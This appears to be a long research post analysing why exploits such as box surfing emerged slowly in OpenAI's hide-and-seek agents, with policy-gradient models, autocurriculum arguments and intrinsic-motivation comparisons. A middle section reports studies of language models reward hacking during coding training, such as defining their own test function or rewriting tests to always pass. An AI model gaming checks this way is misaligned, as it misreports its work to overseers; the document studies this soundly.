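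Running so many games at once is less of a problem. A batch of 10 timesteps from each of the five agents in every game would be about 2.5 times OpenAI's default, and OpenAI found that doubling the batch size made little difference to the number of games needed. Madrona also keeps more than three quarters of its speed with only 8,000 games in parallel.

A still faster simulator wouldn't help much, though, because 46% of the work would remain even if simulation took no time. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) presents a simulator for multi-agent search tasks that took up a much smaller share of the time in training tests, less than 3%.

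### Would the exploits survive new physics?

Madrona's version uses physics code that corrects the positions of colliding bodies and then updates their velocities, whereas MuJoCo, which OpenAI used, computes contact forces. Ramp removal depends on what happens when a ramp sinks into a wall, so it could stop working in Madrona or become easier. The same is true of ramp launching if deep overlap throws the seeker upward.

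Box surfing is more likely to survive, because it comes from the rules for moving and grabbing. A simplified listing of Madrona's code turns a move command into a force on the agent's body without checking that the agent is touching the ground. The full program may include that check. If it doesn't, and a grab still binds an agent to a box underneath it, seekers in Madrona should be able to surf.

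Anyone with a suitable GPU could test for box surfing in a few days. They would first place a seeker on top of a box and check whether it can move. They would then train agents from scratch and count the games in which seekers surf, a figure OpenAI did not report.

### Starting games partway through

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* describes a way to train agents with less play, rather than running the play faster. Its co-author Yi Wu also worked on OpenAI's original experiments, so this rebuild is not entirely independent.

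In ordinary self-play, every game starts at the beginning, so agents can practice the last step of a long plan only in games where they have already completed the earlier steps. The researchers illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player has to win several rounds in a row to get any reward, and a single draw or loss ends the game. If both players choose at random, the chance of winning ten rounds is $1/3^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049.

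If the program can save the game after each round won and start new games from there, each further round takes three attempts on average, so the player gets through all ten in about 30 attempts. Learning to play well takes longer than getting through once, but it follows the same pattern. In the researchers' tests with up to ten rounds, the amount of play needed grew exponentially with the number of rounds when games started from the beginning, but only linearly when they started from saved points.

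Their method, Subgame Automatic Curriculum Learning, saves the situations that agents reach and keeps up to 10,000 that differ as much as possible from one another. It starts 70% of new games from a saved situation and the rest from the normal beginning. To choose among the saved situations, it gives each one a weight:

$$w(s) = \alpha\,D(s)^2 + S(s)$$

Both terms are calculated from the value networks' predictions for situation $s$, with both teams' predictions expressed from one side's point of view. $D(s)$ is the average change in these predictions since the previous version of the networks, $S(s)$ is the variance between the networks' current predictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The weight is high if the predictions have just changed a lot or differ widely between networks, since either suggests that the agents still have something to learn from that situation.

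The researchers tested this in a quadrant game with one seeker, two hiders, one box and one ramp. Each game lasted 80 timesteps. Agents could see everything and, unlike in OpenAI's quadrant game, could lock the ramp. The method mostly started games with hiders already inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and with the seeker near a wall while it was learning to use the ramp. All four stages appeared, and the method needed half as much play as ordinary self-play.

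The method could plausibly make box surfing appear sooner too. If a seeker ended up on top of a box by accident, the program would save that situation and could start many later games from it. In OpenAI's setup, the same accident contributed to at most four optimization steps. But an agent would still have to get onto a box once before the program could save the situation. The value networks' predictions for that situation would also have to change or differ from one another. If the networks all steadily predicted that a seeker on a box at the edge of the arena would lose, the situation would get a low weight and games would rarely start there.

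The quadrant test couldn't settle this. The researchers treated ramp defense as the game's known Nash equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing only its own strategy, and counted the last stage as complete when the hiders' average reward reached 40. The equilibrium assumption is reasonable in an arena whose only box usually ends up locked in a doorway, but OpenAI's team had made a similar assumption about the main game and turned out to be wrong.

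### Players that already know what ramps are for

In October 2026, the developer MirroS and researchers at three Chinese universities published *AgentGarten*, in which one hider played against one seeker. Both players were GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model that had already learned about objects, tools and geometry from its training data.

The players saw the game only through first-person images. A physics program kept track of where everything was and passed the shapes in view to a video model, which turned them into realistic pictures. Neither player received coordinates or the other's view. Agents had already learned to play from images in *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a different game built in Unity, where they trained with PPO for 8 million steps. The way the players acted and learned in the newer game was new.

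In AgentGarten, an agent acts by writing a short Python program that moves the player or handles an object, and then looks at the result. The hider prepares the scene first and then hands control to the seeker, so the two don't move at the same time. Each role also keeps a "playbook" of short notes, each with one lesson, which may include code. The playbooks started empty.

Each round consisted of five games with different layouts. After each round, both sides reviewed their own programs and images, worked out what had gone wrong, and added notes for the next round. The lessons therefore accumulated as text that people can read, rather than in a network's parameters as with OpenAI's agents.

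Hiders had built a shelter out of panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers had crossed a wall with a ramp by round 10, after at most 50. OpenAI's agents took about 25 million games to build a shelter and about 100 million to use a ramp.

One game that MirroS highlighted helps explain how so few attempts could be enough. A seeker ran up a ramp, jumped and fell short of the wall, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. For OpenAI's seekers, a near miss like this earned no more reward than wandering around. Astra could identify from the picture that the ramp was too far away and correct this on its next attempt.

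### Why 20 games against 25 million is not a ratio

The AgentGarten researchers warned against treating their comparison as "a direct sample-efficiency ratio", which would make Astra more than a million times as efficient at learning to build shelters. However, their abstract contrasts 4 rounds with "millions" as evidence of a gain in learning efficiency.

The warning is right, because OpenAI's agents began with random networks and had to discover that boxes move, that walls block sight and that a ramp leads upward. Astra knew this before its first game and had to learn how to carry out a familiar plan with unfamiliar controls and imperfect pictures. The count of 20 games also excludes the training that gave Astra its knowledge. Astra's job was harder in one respect, since OpenAI's agents received the exact positions of the objects they could see.

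Astra may even have learned about this game in training, since OpenAI's experiment received a lot of press coverage and a large collection of web text very likely includes descriptions of forts, ramps and ramp defense. MirroS printed the instructions for players in four other simulated worlds but not for hide-and-seek, so its report also doesn't show how much the players were told about panels and ramps.

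A more basic problem is that the results come from the developer's own account of one recorded run, with no comparison group playing without playbooks. MirroS reported when each strategy had appeared, but not how often players used it afterward. Suppose a hider with no notes had a 5% chance of building a shelter in any one game. It would have about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 games ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), without having learned anything. For ramps, the same 5% chance per game would give about a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 games.

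The four other worlds show how uneven such short runs can be. In one, a player drives a loader around a quarry and can score up to 100 points. It made one attempt in each of four successive rounds and scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9. One attempt isn't enough to know whether the player could repeat the last score.

### Familiar strategies and unfamiliar quirks

Even with these weaknesses, it is very unlikely that a player starting from random movements would have crossed a wall with a ramp within 50 games. Prior knowledge almost certainly shortens the search for strategies that people already know. The AgentGarten experiment did not test whether it also shortens the search for simulator quirks.

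The report describes no box surfing, and the seekers had little reason to ride a box if they could carry a ramp to the wall. OpenAI's seekers surfed to get around hiders that had locked the ramps away, and MirroS did not report that its hiders ever did this.

Prior knowledge could make a quirk harder to find. What Astra has learned about real objects suggests that a person standing on a crate can't move it across a room by pulling on it, so a sensible player wouldn't try. OpenAI's agents had no such expectations, and they tried many pointless actions over hundreds of millions of games.

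On the other hand, a player like Astra could make much better use of a lucky accident. If a box slid along under a seeker, the seeker could record the event in its playbook, and every later seeker could test it deliberately. Such a player could also look for odd physics from the start, by trying each action in unusual positions and noting anything that didn't behave like the real world.

Box surfing would make a poor test because Astra was probably trained on descriptions of it, so a seeker that surfed might only be repeating them. A better experiment would add a quirk to the game that nobody has written about, block the ordinary ways into the fort, and compare how many games seekers with and without their playbooks need to find the quirk.

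## Why a rare behavior stays rare and then spreads

OpenAI's agents had to do something by accident before training could reinforce it, whereas a player like GPT-6 Astra can begin with a plan. The game allowed ramp use, box surfing and the seeker trap long before the agents learned them. Luck explains part of the delay. The rest probably comes from policy-gradient methods, which amplify a rare behavior very slowly even when it earns a high reward.

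### How often the buffer contains an accident

PPO can reinforce only what happens in recent games. The hide-and-seek buffer holds 320,000 chunks of 10 timesteps each, or about 13,300 episodes if each chunk records what one agent saw and did.

Suppose a seeker manages to surf on a box in one episode in 100,000. The chance that a given buffer contains at least one surf is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{13{,}333}\approx 12.5\%.$$

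Seven out of eight buffers contain no surfing, so training on them can't reward it, no matter how many points it would have earned. The table gives the same calculation for other rates. Its last column counts one seeker per game.

| Rate of success | Chance that a buffer contains one | Expected successes in the 270 million games before surfing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 27,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.5% | 2,700 |
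| 1 in 1 million | 1.3% | 270 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.27 |

If the rate had been one in a billion, the agents would probably have played through the whole plateau without a single success. EleutherAI, an AI research group, argues similarly that if a language model is expected to exploit its task far less than once during a training run, the run is very unlikely to make it do so habitually. The group adds that such low rates are hard to estimate, partly because many different texts can count as an exploit.

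A lucky episode also leaves the buffer quickly. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, each optimization step made 60 smaller adjustments using 64,000 chunks apiece, or 12 passes through the buffer. A chunk took part in at most four steps, so training could use it up to 48 times. Clipping limits the benefit of this repetition because it removes the incentive to raise an action's probability more than 20% above its level when the agent took it. For training to reinforce surfing further, an agent has to do it again.

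These limits don't fully explain the plateau. Suppose that each buffer containing a surf makes surfing 20% more common, and that nothing undoes the gain. Starting from one episode in 100,000, seekers would surf in 10% of episodes after about 90 buffers, or 1.2 million episodes of one agent's experience. The plateau lasted 270 million games. Either successful surfs were much rarer than one in 100,000, or a typical success had a much smaller lasting effect on how often seekers surfed.

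### A choice between two actions

A very small model shows how a success can do so little. An agent chooses between two actions, and the better one pays $D$ more than the other. Let $p$ be the probability that it picks the better action. The policy stores a single number $\theta$, called a logit, and converts it into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of about −9.2 means one in 10,000. The expected payoff is $Dp$ plus a constant. Gradient ascent moves $\theta$ at a speed equal to the effect that a small change in $\theta$ would have on the expected payoff:

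$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=D\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}=D\,p(1-p)$$

To find how fast the probability itself changes, multiply by $dp/d\theta$ again:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

A rare action is slow to become common for two reasons. The agent seldom takes it, so it contributes little to the gradient. Its probability also changes very little when its logit does move. Adding 0.1 to the logit raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but it raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 only to about 1.1 in 10,000.

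Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from $p_0$ to $p_1$:

$$t=\frac{1}{D}\left[\,2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{1-p}-\frac{1}{p}\,\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

With $D=1$, the probability of the better action takes about 10,004 units of time to rise from 0.0001 to 0.1, and then about 27 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The units are arbitrary and don't convert into games or hours. About half of the first period passes before the probability doubles to 0.0002.

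The length of the plateau depends on the update rule as well as on how rare the action is. The natural gradient corrects for how weakly small probabilities respond to updates, and the equation becomes $dp/dt=D\,p(1-p)$. A rare action's probability then grows at a nearly constant percentage rate, and the first climb takes about 7 units of time instead of 10,004.

| Change in probability | Time with $p^2(1-p)^2$ | Time with $p(1-p)$ |
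|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 9,005 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 | 4.4 |

The two rules would also produce different curves in data. While $p$ is small, the $p^2$ rule makes the average number of games between surfs, $1/p$, fall in a straight line, by $D$ per unit of time. Under the other rule, the rate of surfing would double at regular intervals. OpenAI published no count of surfs, so nobody can check which curve fits better.

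### Slow learning without bad luck

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a plateau that did not depend on chance, because they gave the algorithm the exact gradient, as if it had tried every action infinitely often. The three available actions gave rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Two policies each started by choosing the worst action 94% of the time and differed only in how they split the remaining 6% between the other two.

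When the policy started with a 5% probability of choosing the best action and 1% for the middling one, it was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those probabilities were swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the middling action.

This happens because an action's logit grows at a rate proportional to its probability multiplied by how far its payoff exceeds the current average. In the bad start, the average payoff is about 0.15. Both of the better actions pay well above that, but the middling one is five times as common as the best one, so its logit grows more than four times as fast. Once the policy chooses the middling action nearly every time, the average is close to 0.9. The best action is then rare and has an advantage of only 0.1, so its logit grows slowly.

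A similar effect could have kept surfing rare. Seekers that walk around a fort looking for gaps will sometimes find one, since not every hider builds well. As they get better at this, their average reward rises, so an occasional surf exceeds it by less.

Mei and colleagues also proved that after $t$ updates the policy's shortfall is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If $c$ is ten times lower, guaranteeing the same maximum shortfall takes a hundred times as many updates. Learning can be far slower in games with many situations. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes specially constructed problems on which the same method takes exponential time or longer to get even moderately close to the best policy. Most games need not take nearly that long.

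### Skills that get in each other's way

Hide-and-seek agents learn many skills with one network, and this can lengthen a plateau. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the smallest example. An agent faces two situations, each with its own correct action, and the policy has one parameter that affects both. If $p$ and $q$ are the agent's chances of acting correctly in situations 1 and 2, then

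$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\,p^2(1-p)^2-p(1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

The first term is the two-action model with $D=2$. The subtracted term represents interference between the two skills, since moving the shared parameter to improve one makes the other worse.

Suppose the agent is right 1% of the time in situation 1 and 50% of the time in situation 2. The first term is about 0.0002 and the interference is about 0.0025, so accuracy in situation 1 falls. If it stayed at 1%, it would start to improve only once the agent was right about 98% of the time in situation 2. In practice, it has fallen below 1% by then, so it takes longer to rise.

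Schaul and colleagues also simulated an agent with eight such skills. It typically learned a few of them together and then the rest one at a time, with a plateau before each. The plateaus lengthened roughly exponentially, so the last skill took by far the longest. The resulting learning curves rise in steps, much like the published history of hide-and-seek.

The plateaus went away when each skill had its own network, and also when the agent learned from random actions instead of its own choices. Making even 10% of the actions random keeps the learning signal from vanishing when the agent has no skill. This works well when a skill is a single action, but it would help much less with surfing, because a random sequence of actions very rarely produces a surf.

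Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate policy networks learned more slowly than agents sharing one, which counts against interference as the cause of the hide-and-seek plateaus. If hiding and seeking had interfered with each other inside the shared network, separating them should have made learning faster. However, a seeker's own skills could still have interfered with one another. Schaul and colleagues themselves caution that reinforcement learning with large networks does not always plateau, even on complex tasks.

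### Long chains and partial success

A surf takes six steps, from fetching a box to dropping into the fort. If each step works 10% of the time, an agent completes all six once in a million attempts.

Each step also pays off only when all the others work. In a chain of $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the payoff gap for any single step is $D\,p^{n-1}$ instead of $D$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=D\,p^{\,n+1}(1-p)^2.$$

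Because the probabilities of the six steps multiply, the behavior spreads very slowly at first and then quickly. When the probability of each step rises from 10% to 20%, the whole sequence becomes 64 times as common.

Training also gives little credit to the first steps in the chain. OpenAI set $\lambda$ in the advantage formula to 0.95. Together with the discount of 0.998, this halves the weight of a surprise for every 13 timesteps between it and the action. If a seeker spots a hider 90 timesteps after first grabbing a box, less than 1% of that surprise counts toward the grab. Training can give the grab more credit once the value network has learned that a box beside a ramp is promising, but learning this takes more successes.

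Rewards along the way can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose a trick has two halves and an agent gets each right 1% of the time, so the whole trick works once in 10,000 attempts. If only the complete trick earns a reward ($D=1$), the equation with $n=2$ gives about 5,200 units of time before each half works 90% of the time. Now suppose the first half also earns 0.1 by itself, a tenth of the full reward. The agent can master the first half in about 1,215 units from that small reward alone and then needs about 135 more for the second, which cuts the total wait to about a quarter.

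This fits the order of the stages. Hiders took 25 million episodes to learn to build forts, which earn them some reward even when half-finished. Seekers took another 75 million to learn to use ramps, which earn nothing if left short of the wall. Surfing may fall between the two, because a seeker could spot a hider over a wall while still far from the fort, but it also involves more steps. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just three cases and they differ in many other ways.

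### Normalizing, clipping and randomness

OpenAI's training differed from plain gradient ascent in several ways, some of which speed up the growth of a rare behavior. Before each optimization step, the system rescaled the advantages across the buffer so that their average was 0 and their standard deviation was 1. In the two-action model, the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is tiny when the better action is rare. Dividing by it magnifies the rare successes:

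$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\left[p(1-p)\right]^{3/2}$$

The speed of learning no longer depends on the payoff gap. The behavior's probability now takes about 195 units of time to rise from 0.0001 to 0.1, instead of 10,004, and about 11 more to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

Rescaling probably helped much less in hide-and-seek than in the two-action model. In that model, advantages vary only with the choice of action, but in a real game they also vary because a hider bumped into a ramp or a seeker happened to start near an open doorway. If this other variation makes up most of the standard deviation, rescaling divides the advantages by a roughly constant number, and the slower $p^2$ rule applies again.

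Clipping holds back the growth of a behavior that is already spreading. If an action's probability can usefully rise by only 20% with each round of new play, it needs at least 38 rounds to go from 0.0001 to 0.1 and 12 more to reach 0.9, however good it is. That could turn a sudden switch into a gradual one. It can't account for the long plateau, though, which contained up to about 320,000 optimization steps. (This assumes that training used every agent's experience, with four agents in an average game, and took the full four steps with each chunk.)

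Clipping also limits a chain of actions less tightly than a single action, because it applies to each timestep separately. If all six actions in a surf become 20% more likely in one round, surfs become about three times as common.

The entropy bonus, a small reward for staying random, makes little difference at OpenAI's setting of 0.01. In the two-action model without rescaling, it affects an action with a probability of 0.0001 as much as raising $D$ from 1 to 1.09 would, which shortens the wait by less than a tenth. Mei and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus can make a policy settle much faster, though the policy it settles on differs slightly from the best one. They also pointed out that the bonus doesn't solve exploration, because it encourages randomness regardless of what the agent has yet to find out.

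The two-action model also holds $D$ fixed. But in hide-and-seek, surfing was worth little until the hiders had built forts and locked away the ramps, so it may not have started to spread until then.

### Counting exploits while language models learn to code

Other researchers have directly tracked the share of exploits while training language models. Researchers in that field usually call such exploits reward hacking, meaning that a model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

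In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, using two small language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. A model got 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests. In one version, the prompt named the function that would check the solution, "run_tests()", but didn't show the function's code. A model could write its own function with that name and get full marks for passing its own tests.

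Deng and colleagues sorted all 19.3 million attempts into hacks, correct solutions and everything else. They defined hacks broadly, to include failed hacks and correct solutions that came with a harmful test function. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

Deng and colleagues found that some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset than models that had hardly hacked at all. If the two-action model applied directly, the initial rate of hacking would largely determine the onset, since the wait in that model is roughly proportional to $1/p$. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the onset.

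More attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, partly because a rare hack is more likely to appear. If a model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing a hack on a given problem is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 6.2% with 64. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also scores each attempt against the others on the same problem, so a lone success stands out more in a larger group. If one attempt in 16 succeeds and the other 15 all earn the same lower reward, the success scores 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. With one success in 64, the figure is 7.9. In hide-and-seek, a single surf was instead compared with a buffer full of unrelated games.

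Onset also varied considerably between runs with the same settings. For each of eight training setups, Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five others, and the predictions were off by 24% on average. Their simulator was off by only 11%, although they had fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and then applied it to the larger one. The episode counts for hide-and-seek, which come from three runs, may vary just as much.

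The simulator, SimHack, tracks the chances of a hack and of a correct solution on every problem. At each step it draws random attempts and adjusts the chances according to how those attempts scored. In the simulator, a hack on one problem can also make hacks on other problems more likely, so a hack can spread to a problem where it has never occurred. This is the reverse of the interference that Schaul and colleagues studied, where learning one skill suppresses another. Because the researchers estimated these effects from data, the simulator's accuracy supports the general idea of random discovery followed by reinforcement, but not the $p^2$ formula.

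### When honest work pays badly

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tracked the same kind of exploit in two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Hacking rose, fell and rose again in five separate runs for each model.

1. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but rarely gained from it, because they wrote real tests that their own solutions failed.
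2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. The problems were of medium or high difficulty, and few attempts succeeded.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail. These successful hacks came to dominate the rest of training.

A count of all attempts to tamper with the tests would have started high and then dipped, while successful hacks went from rare to dominant. Surfing could show a similar mismatch, since the number of seekers standing on boxes might change long before or long after the number that reached a fort.

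Wu and Tang also varied the payoff gap. In their setup, a hack and an honest solution earn the same 3.5 points when they work, so the gap depends on how often each works. A hack that never fails earns an average of 2.4 points more than an honest attempt that passes 20% of the time, and 0.3 points more than one that passes 90% of the time.

When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Successful hacks appeared sooner in both models when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that the payoff gap helps determine when an exploit spreads, because the researchers changed the gap deliberately instead of comparing runs that happened to differ.

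Not every exploit spreads this quickly. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen models. A likely reason for the difference is that EleutherAI's problems contained 26 types of exploit, whereas a fake test function works on every problem in Deng and colleagues' set. The EleutherAI researchers suspected that Qwen models don't readily carry hacking over from one problem to another.

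### What a language model knows beforehand

Deng and colleagues' training runs were far smaller than hide-and-seek's, averaging about 230 steps and 59,000 attempts each. A hack that started at a rate of one in a million attempts would probably not have occurred in a run of that size, so the hacks that took over must usually have started out much more common. A plateau as long as the one before surfing would have lasted longer than the whole run.

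Hacks can start out common because language models have already learned from a great deal of code before this training begins. Wu and Tang's models rewrote tests unprompted from the first step. OpenAI's seekers had no earlier training to draw on, because their networks started from random numbers.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some evidence that prior training matters. The researchers measured hacking on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, before and after training three models on a different task in which they could cheat. The hacking rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialized in code, rose from 4% to 41%, the highest of the three. The paper suggests that extra practice with code made this model more susceptible, though models from different families also differ in other ways.

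Prior knowledge also shortens the chain of steps an agent has to discover. A fake test function may run to dozens of words and symbols, but a model that has seen thousands of test functions can write one without discovering each piece. It mainly has to learn that doing so earns reward. A seeker had to learn both how to do every step of a surf and that surfing was worth doing, and it got no reward for the first steps until the later ones worked.

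## What an opponent adds to exploration

The seekers had little reason to learn surfing until the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Before that, a seeker could drag a ramp to the fort instead of riding a box there. OpenAI attributes all six strategies to this kind of pressure between opponents. But the pressure only gave the seekers a reason to surf, and they took another 270 million episodes to discover how.

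### The autocurriculum argument

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) introduced the term autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They start with a solitaire version of the board game Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones, turns the game into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

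An opponent keeps changing which policy works best. Leibo and colleagues call each such change a challenge and a sequence of them an autocurriculum. Researchers usually describe exploration as a trade-off, because an agent that tries something unfamiliar gives up the reward of doing what already works. In an autocurriculum, an agent can keep doing what works and still end up in new situations, because its opponents have changed. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

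Leibo and colleagues also distinguish choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Once the hiders learned to lock the ramps, getting over the wall without moving a ramp immediately became a valuable strategy for the seekers. But the seekers still had to find the particular series of pushes, turns and grabs that would get them over. Leibo and colleagues note that useful complex behavior is extremely unlikely to arise spontaneously.

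### From ramp defense to surfing

The hiders could have influenced the discovery of surfing in three ways: by changing which behaviors earn reward, changing the situations seekers face, and keeping the outcome of games uncertain.

The easiest change to see is in which behaviors are rewarded. In the example game, which uses invented timings, a seeker that surfs finishes with a score of −36. The table compares this with the best score it could get without surfing.

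| What the hiders do | Seeker's best alternative to surfing | Score | Gain from surfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a fort and leave the ramps free | Drag a ramp to the fort | +24 | −60 |
| Build a fort and lock the ramps at the edge | Stay outside | −144 | +108 |
| Build a fort and lock the ramps and all the boxes | Stay outside | −144 | Surfing is impossible |

Against the hiders in the top row, a seeker that already knows how to use ramps loses points by surfing, so training would make surfing rarer until the hiders lock the ramps.

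Surfing would also have helped seekers earlier, between about 25 million and 100 million episodes, when hiders had forts and seekers had not yet learned to use ramps. Seekers learned to use ramps first, probably because this takes fewer steps than surfing. If each step works 10% of the time, the four steps of ramp use succeed a hundred times as often as the six steps of surfing. Ramp defense therefore made surfing worthwhile mainly by blocking an easier way into the forts.

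The hiders also changed the situations in which seekers practiced. PPO learns only from recent play, so seekers trained only in arenas as the current hiders left them. Before ramp defense, a seeker that reached a ramp could haul it to the fort. Afterward, it found the ramp locked at the edge of the arena, where walking up it did not lead into the fort, and it often had most of its 144 timesteps left. Some seekers would have spent that time pushing boxes near the ramps. A locked ramp also stays put when a box or a seeker bumps into it, which should make it easier for the seeker to cross from the ramp to the box.

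On the other hand, the hiders had moved the ramps far from the fort, so a seeker had to drag a box farther out and ride it farther back. It isn't clear whether locking the ramps made accidental surfs more or less common overall. OpenAI could have checked by comparing how often a box ended up beside a ramp before and after the hiders learned ramp defense.

An opponent can also keep the result of a game uncertain. If seekers lost every game by the same 144 points, no action would turn out better than any other, and training would have nothing to reinforce. Self-play is supposed to prevent this by giving each agent an opponent of similar skill. In Go this works almost automatically, because the same program plays both colors and wins about half its games. In hide-and-seek, two equally well-trained teams can still play very one-sided games, because a hider in a sealed fort gets the maximum score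 however good the seekers are.

Varied teams and arenas probably kept the games from becoming completely one-sided after ramp defense. A lone hider, for instance, will sometimes run out of time to finish its fort. If seekers got in during 1% of episodes, the training buffer of about 13,300 episodes would hold about 133 successes. But most of these would train seekers to look for unfinished forts. They would help with surfing only indirectly, by keeping seekers active and training the value network to assign a high value to getting inside.

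By about 110 million episodes, ramp defense had changed both the payoffs and the arenas. These changes alone can't explain why surfing appeared at 380 million episodes instead of 150 million. The rest of the delay probably occurred because successful surfs were rare and so were reinforced slowly. The hiders may also have kept building tighter forts, which would have gradually made the seekers' other ways in less rewarding and surfing more rewarding.

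### Agents that explored alone

To find out what competition adds, OpenAI also trained agents with no opponents. These agents had intrinsic motivation, which means they received rewards for reaching new or unpredictable states instead of for hiding or seeking. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the main method counts how often each state has occurred and pays a reward of

$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}.$$

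Here $S$ is a description of the current state and $N(S)$ is the number of times that state has occurred. The first visit to a state earns 0.1, the hundredth 0.01 and the ten-thousandth 0.001. Each parallel copy of the program keeps its own counts.

Baker and colleagues tried three descriptions of the state, as well as random network distillation, which rewards prediction error. In this method, one network has fixed random parameters and a second learns to predict its output. The second network predicts poorly in unfamiliar states and better as they become familiar, so its error can be used to measure novelty without any counting.

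| Method | What the state description included | Agents | How much the agents and boxes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Positions of the boxes on the floor | 1 | The most |
| Counting | Positions, rotations and velocities of the boxes | 1 | Less |
| Counting | Everything the agents could observe | 1–3 | Much less, especially the boxes |
| Random network distillation | Everything the agents could observe | 1–3 | Slightly better than counting with the same description |

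A likely reason for the decline is that almost every state counts as new when the description is long. The program sorts each number into one of 30 bins, so a box described only by its position has 900 possible states ($30^2$). If the description adds one number for rotation and two for velocity, the box has about 24 million ($30^5$). An agent can then reach a new state by nudging or turning the box slightly, and it gains little by pushing the box across the arena. When the description also includes the agent, the agent can reach new states without touching a box.

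Baker and colleagues called this a severe limitation because someone has to work out in advance which parts of the state matter. Self-play did not require anyone to do this. OpenAI concluded that competition would scale better than intrinsic motivation as environments grow, although the paper says only that it "may".

### What the comparison can support

The results are good evidence that simple counting works badly with long descriptions, but much weaker evidence about which method is better at discovering something like surfing.

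Baker and colleagues used movement as a stand-in for meaningful interaction. A hider that slides a long box one meter into a doorway does something useful, but it scores far lower than an agent that shoves the same box 15 meters to an empty corner. The measure can show that agents have stopped touching the boxes, but not that they are using them sensibly.

The conditions also differed. The exploring agents and their objects started in one quarter of the play area, so that the agents would earn extra reward for spreading out, whereas in hide-and-seek they could start anywhere. The two shorter descriptions were used with a single agent and the full description with one to three, so the number of agents could explain part of the drop in movement. The published graph compares the exploring agents only with one another. OpenAI compared them with hide-and-seek agents by watching their behavior,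 and reported that the hide-and-seek agents built shelters while the exploring agents moved objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion".

It is unsurprising that agents with nobody to hide from didn't build shelters. A fairer test of what an opponent adds would be whether exploring agents ever ride a box, and Baker and colleagues reported no case of this. Some of their exploring agents couldn't have done it, because an agent needs a ramp to get on top of a box, and the researchers removed the ramps when they prepared agents for four of five other tasks.

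Agents rewarded for exploring would probably discover box surfing but not keep doing it. Gliding along on a box is very unusual, so a novelty reward should favor it at first. But the reward for each state falls to a tenth of its initial value after 100 visits, so the agent has to move on to other states to keep earning high rewards. In hide-and-seek, a seeker's reward for surfing stays high until the hiders respond.

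The two kinds of reward could also be combined. Seekers could receive a small bonus for novelty on top of their ordinary reward, and the ordinary reward could then reinforce surfing that the bonus had helped them discover. Baker and colleagues compared the rewards only as alternatives, so their results don't show whether adding a novelty bonus would have shortened the plateau.

### Do the skills carry over?

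If competition produces general skills, hide-and-seek agents should learn related tasks faster than other agents. Baker and colleagues tested this by training agents on five single-agent tasks. Some agents had already trained in hide-and-seek, some had trained with count-based exploration, and some started from scratch.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a hidden box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
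| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Watch boxes disappear behind walls and count them | Slightly worse than the agents trained by counting |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

The result for shelters is striking because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building them. Baker and colleagues believe the agents' skills were "entangled", or too closely tied to one another and to the game to be reused separately. They suspect the gains on the other tasks came from better representations of objects rather than from reused skills.

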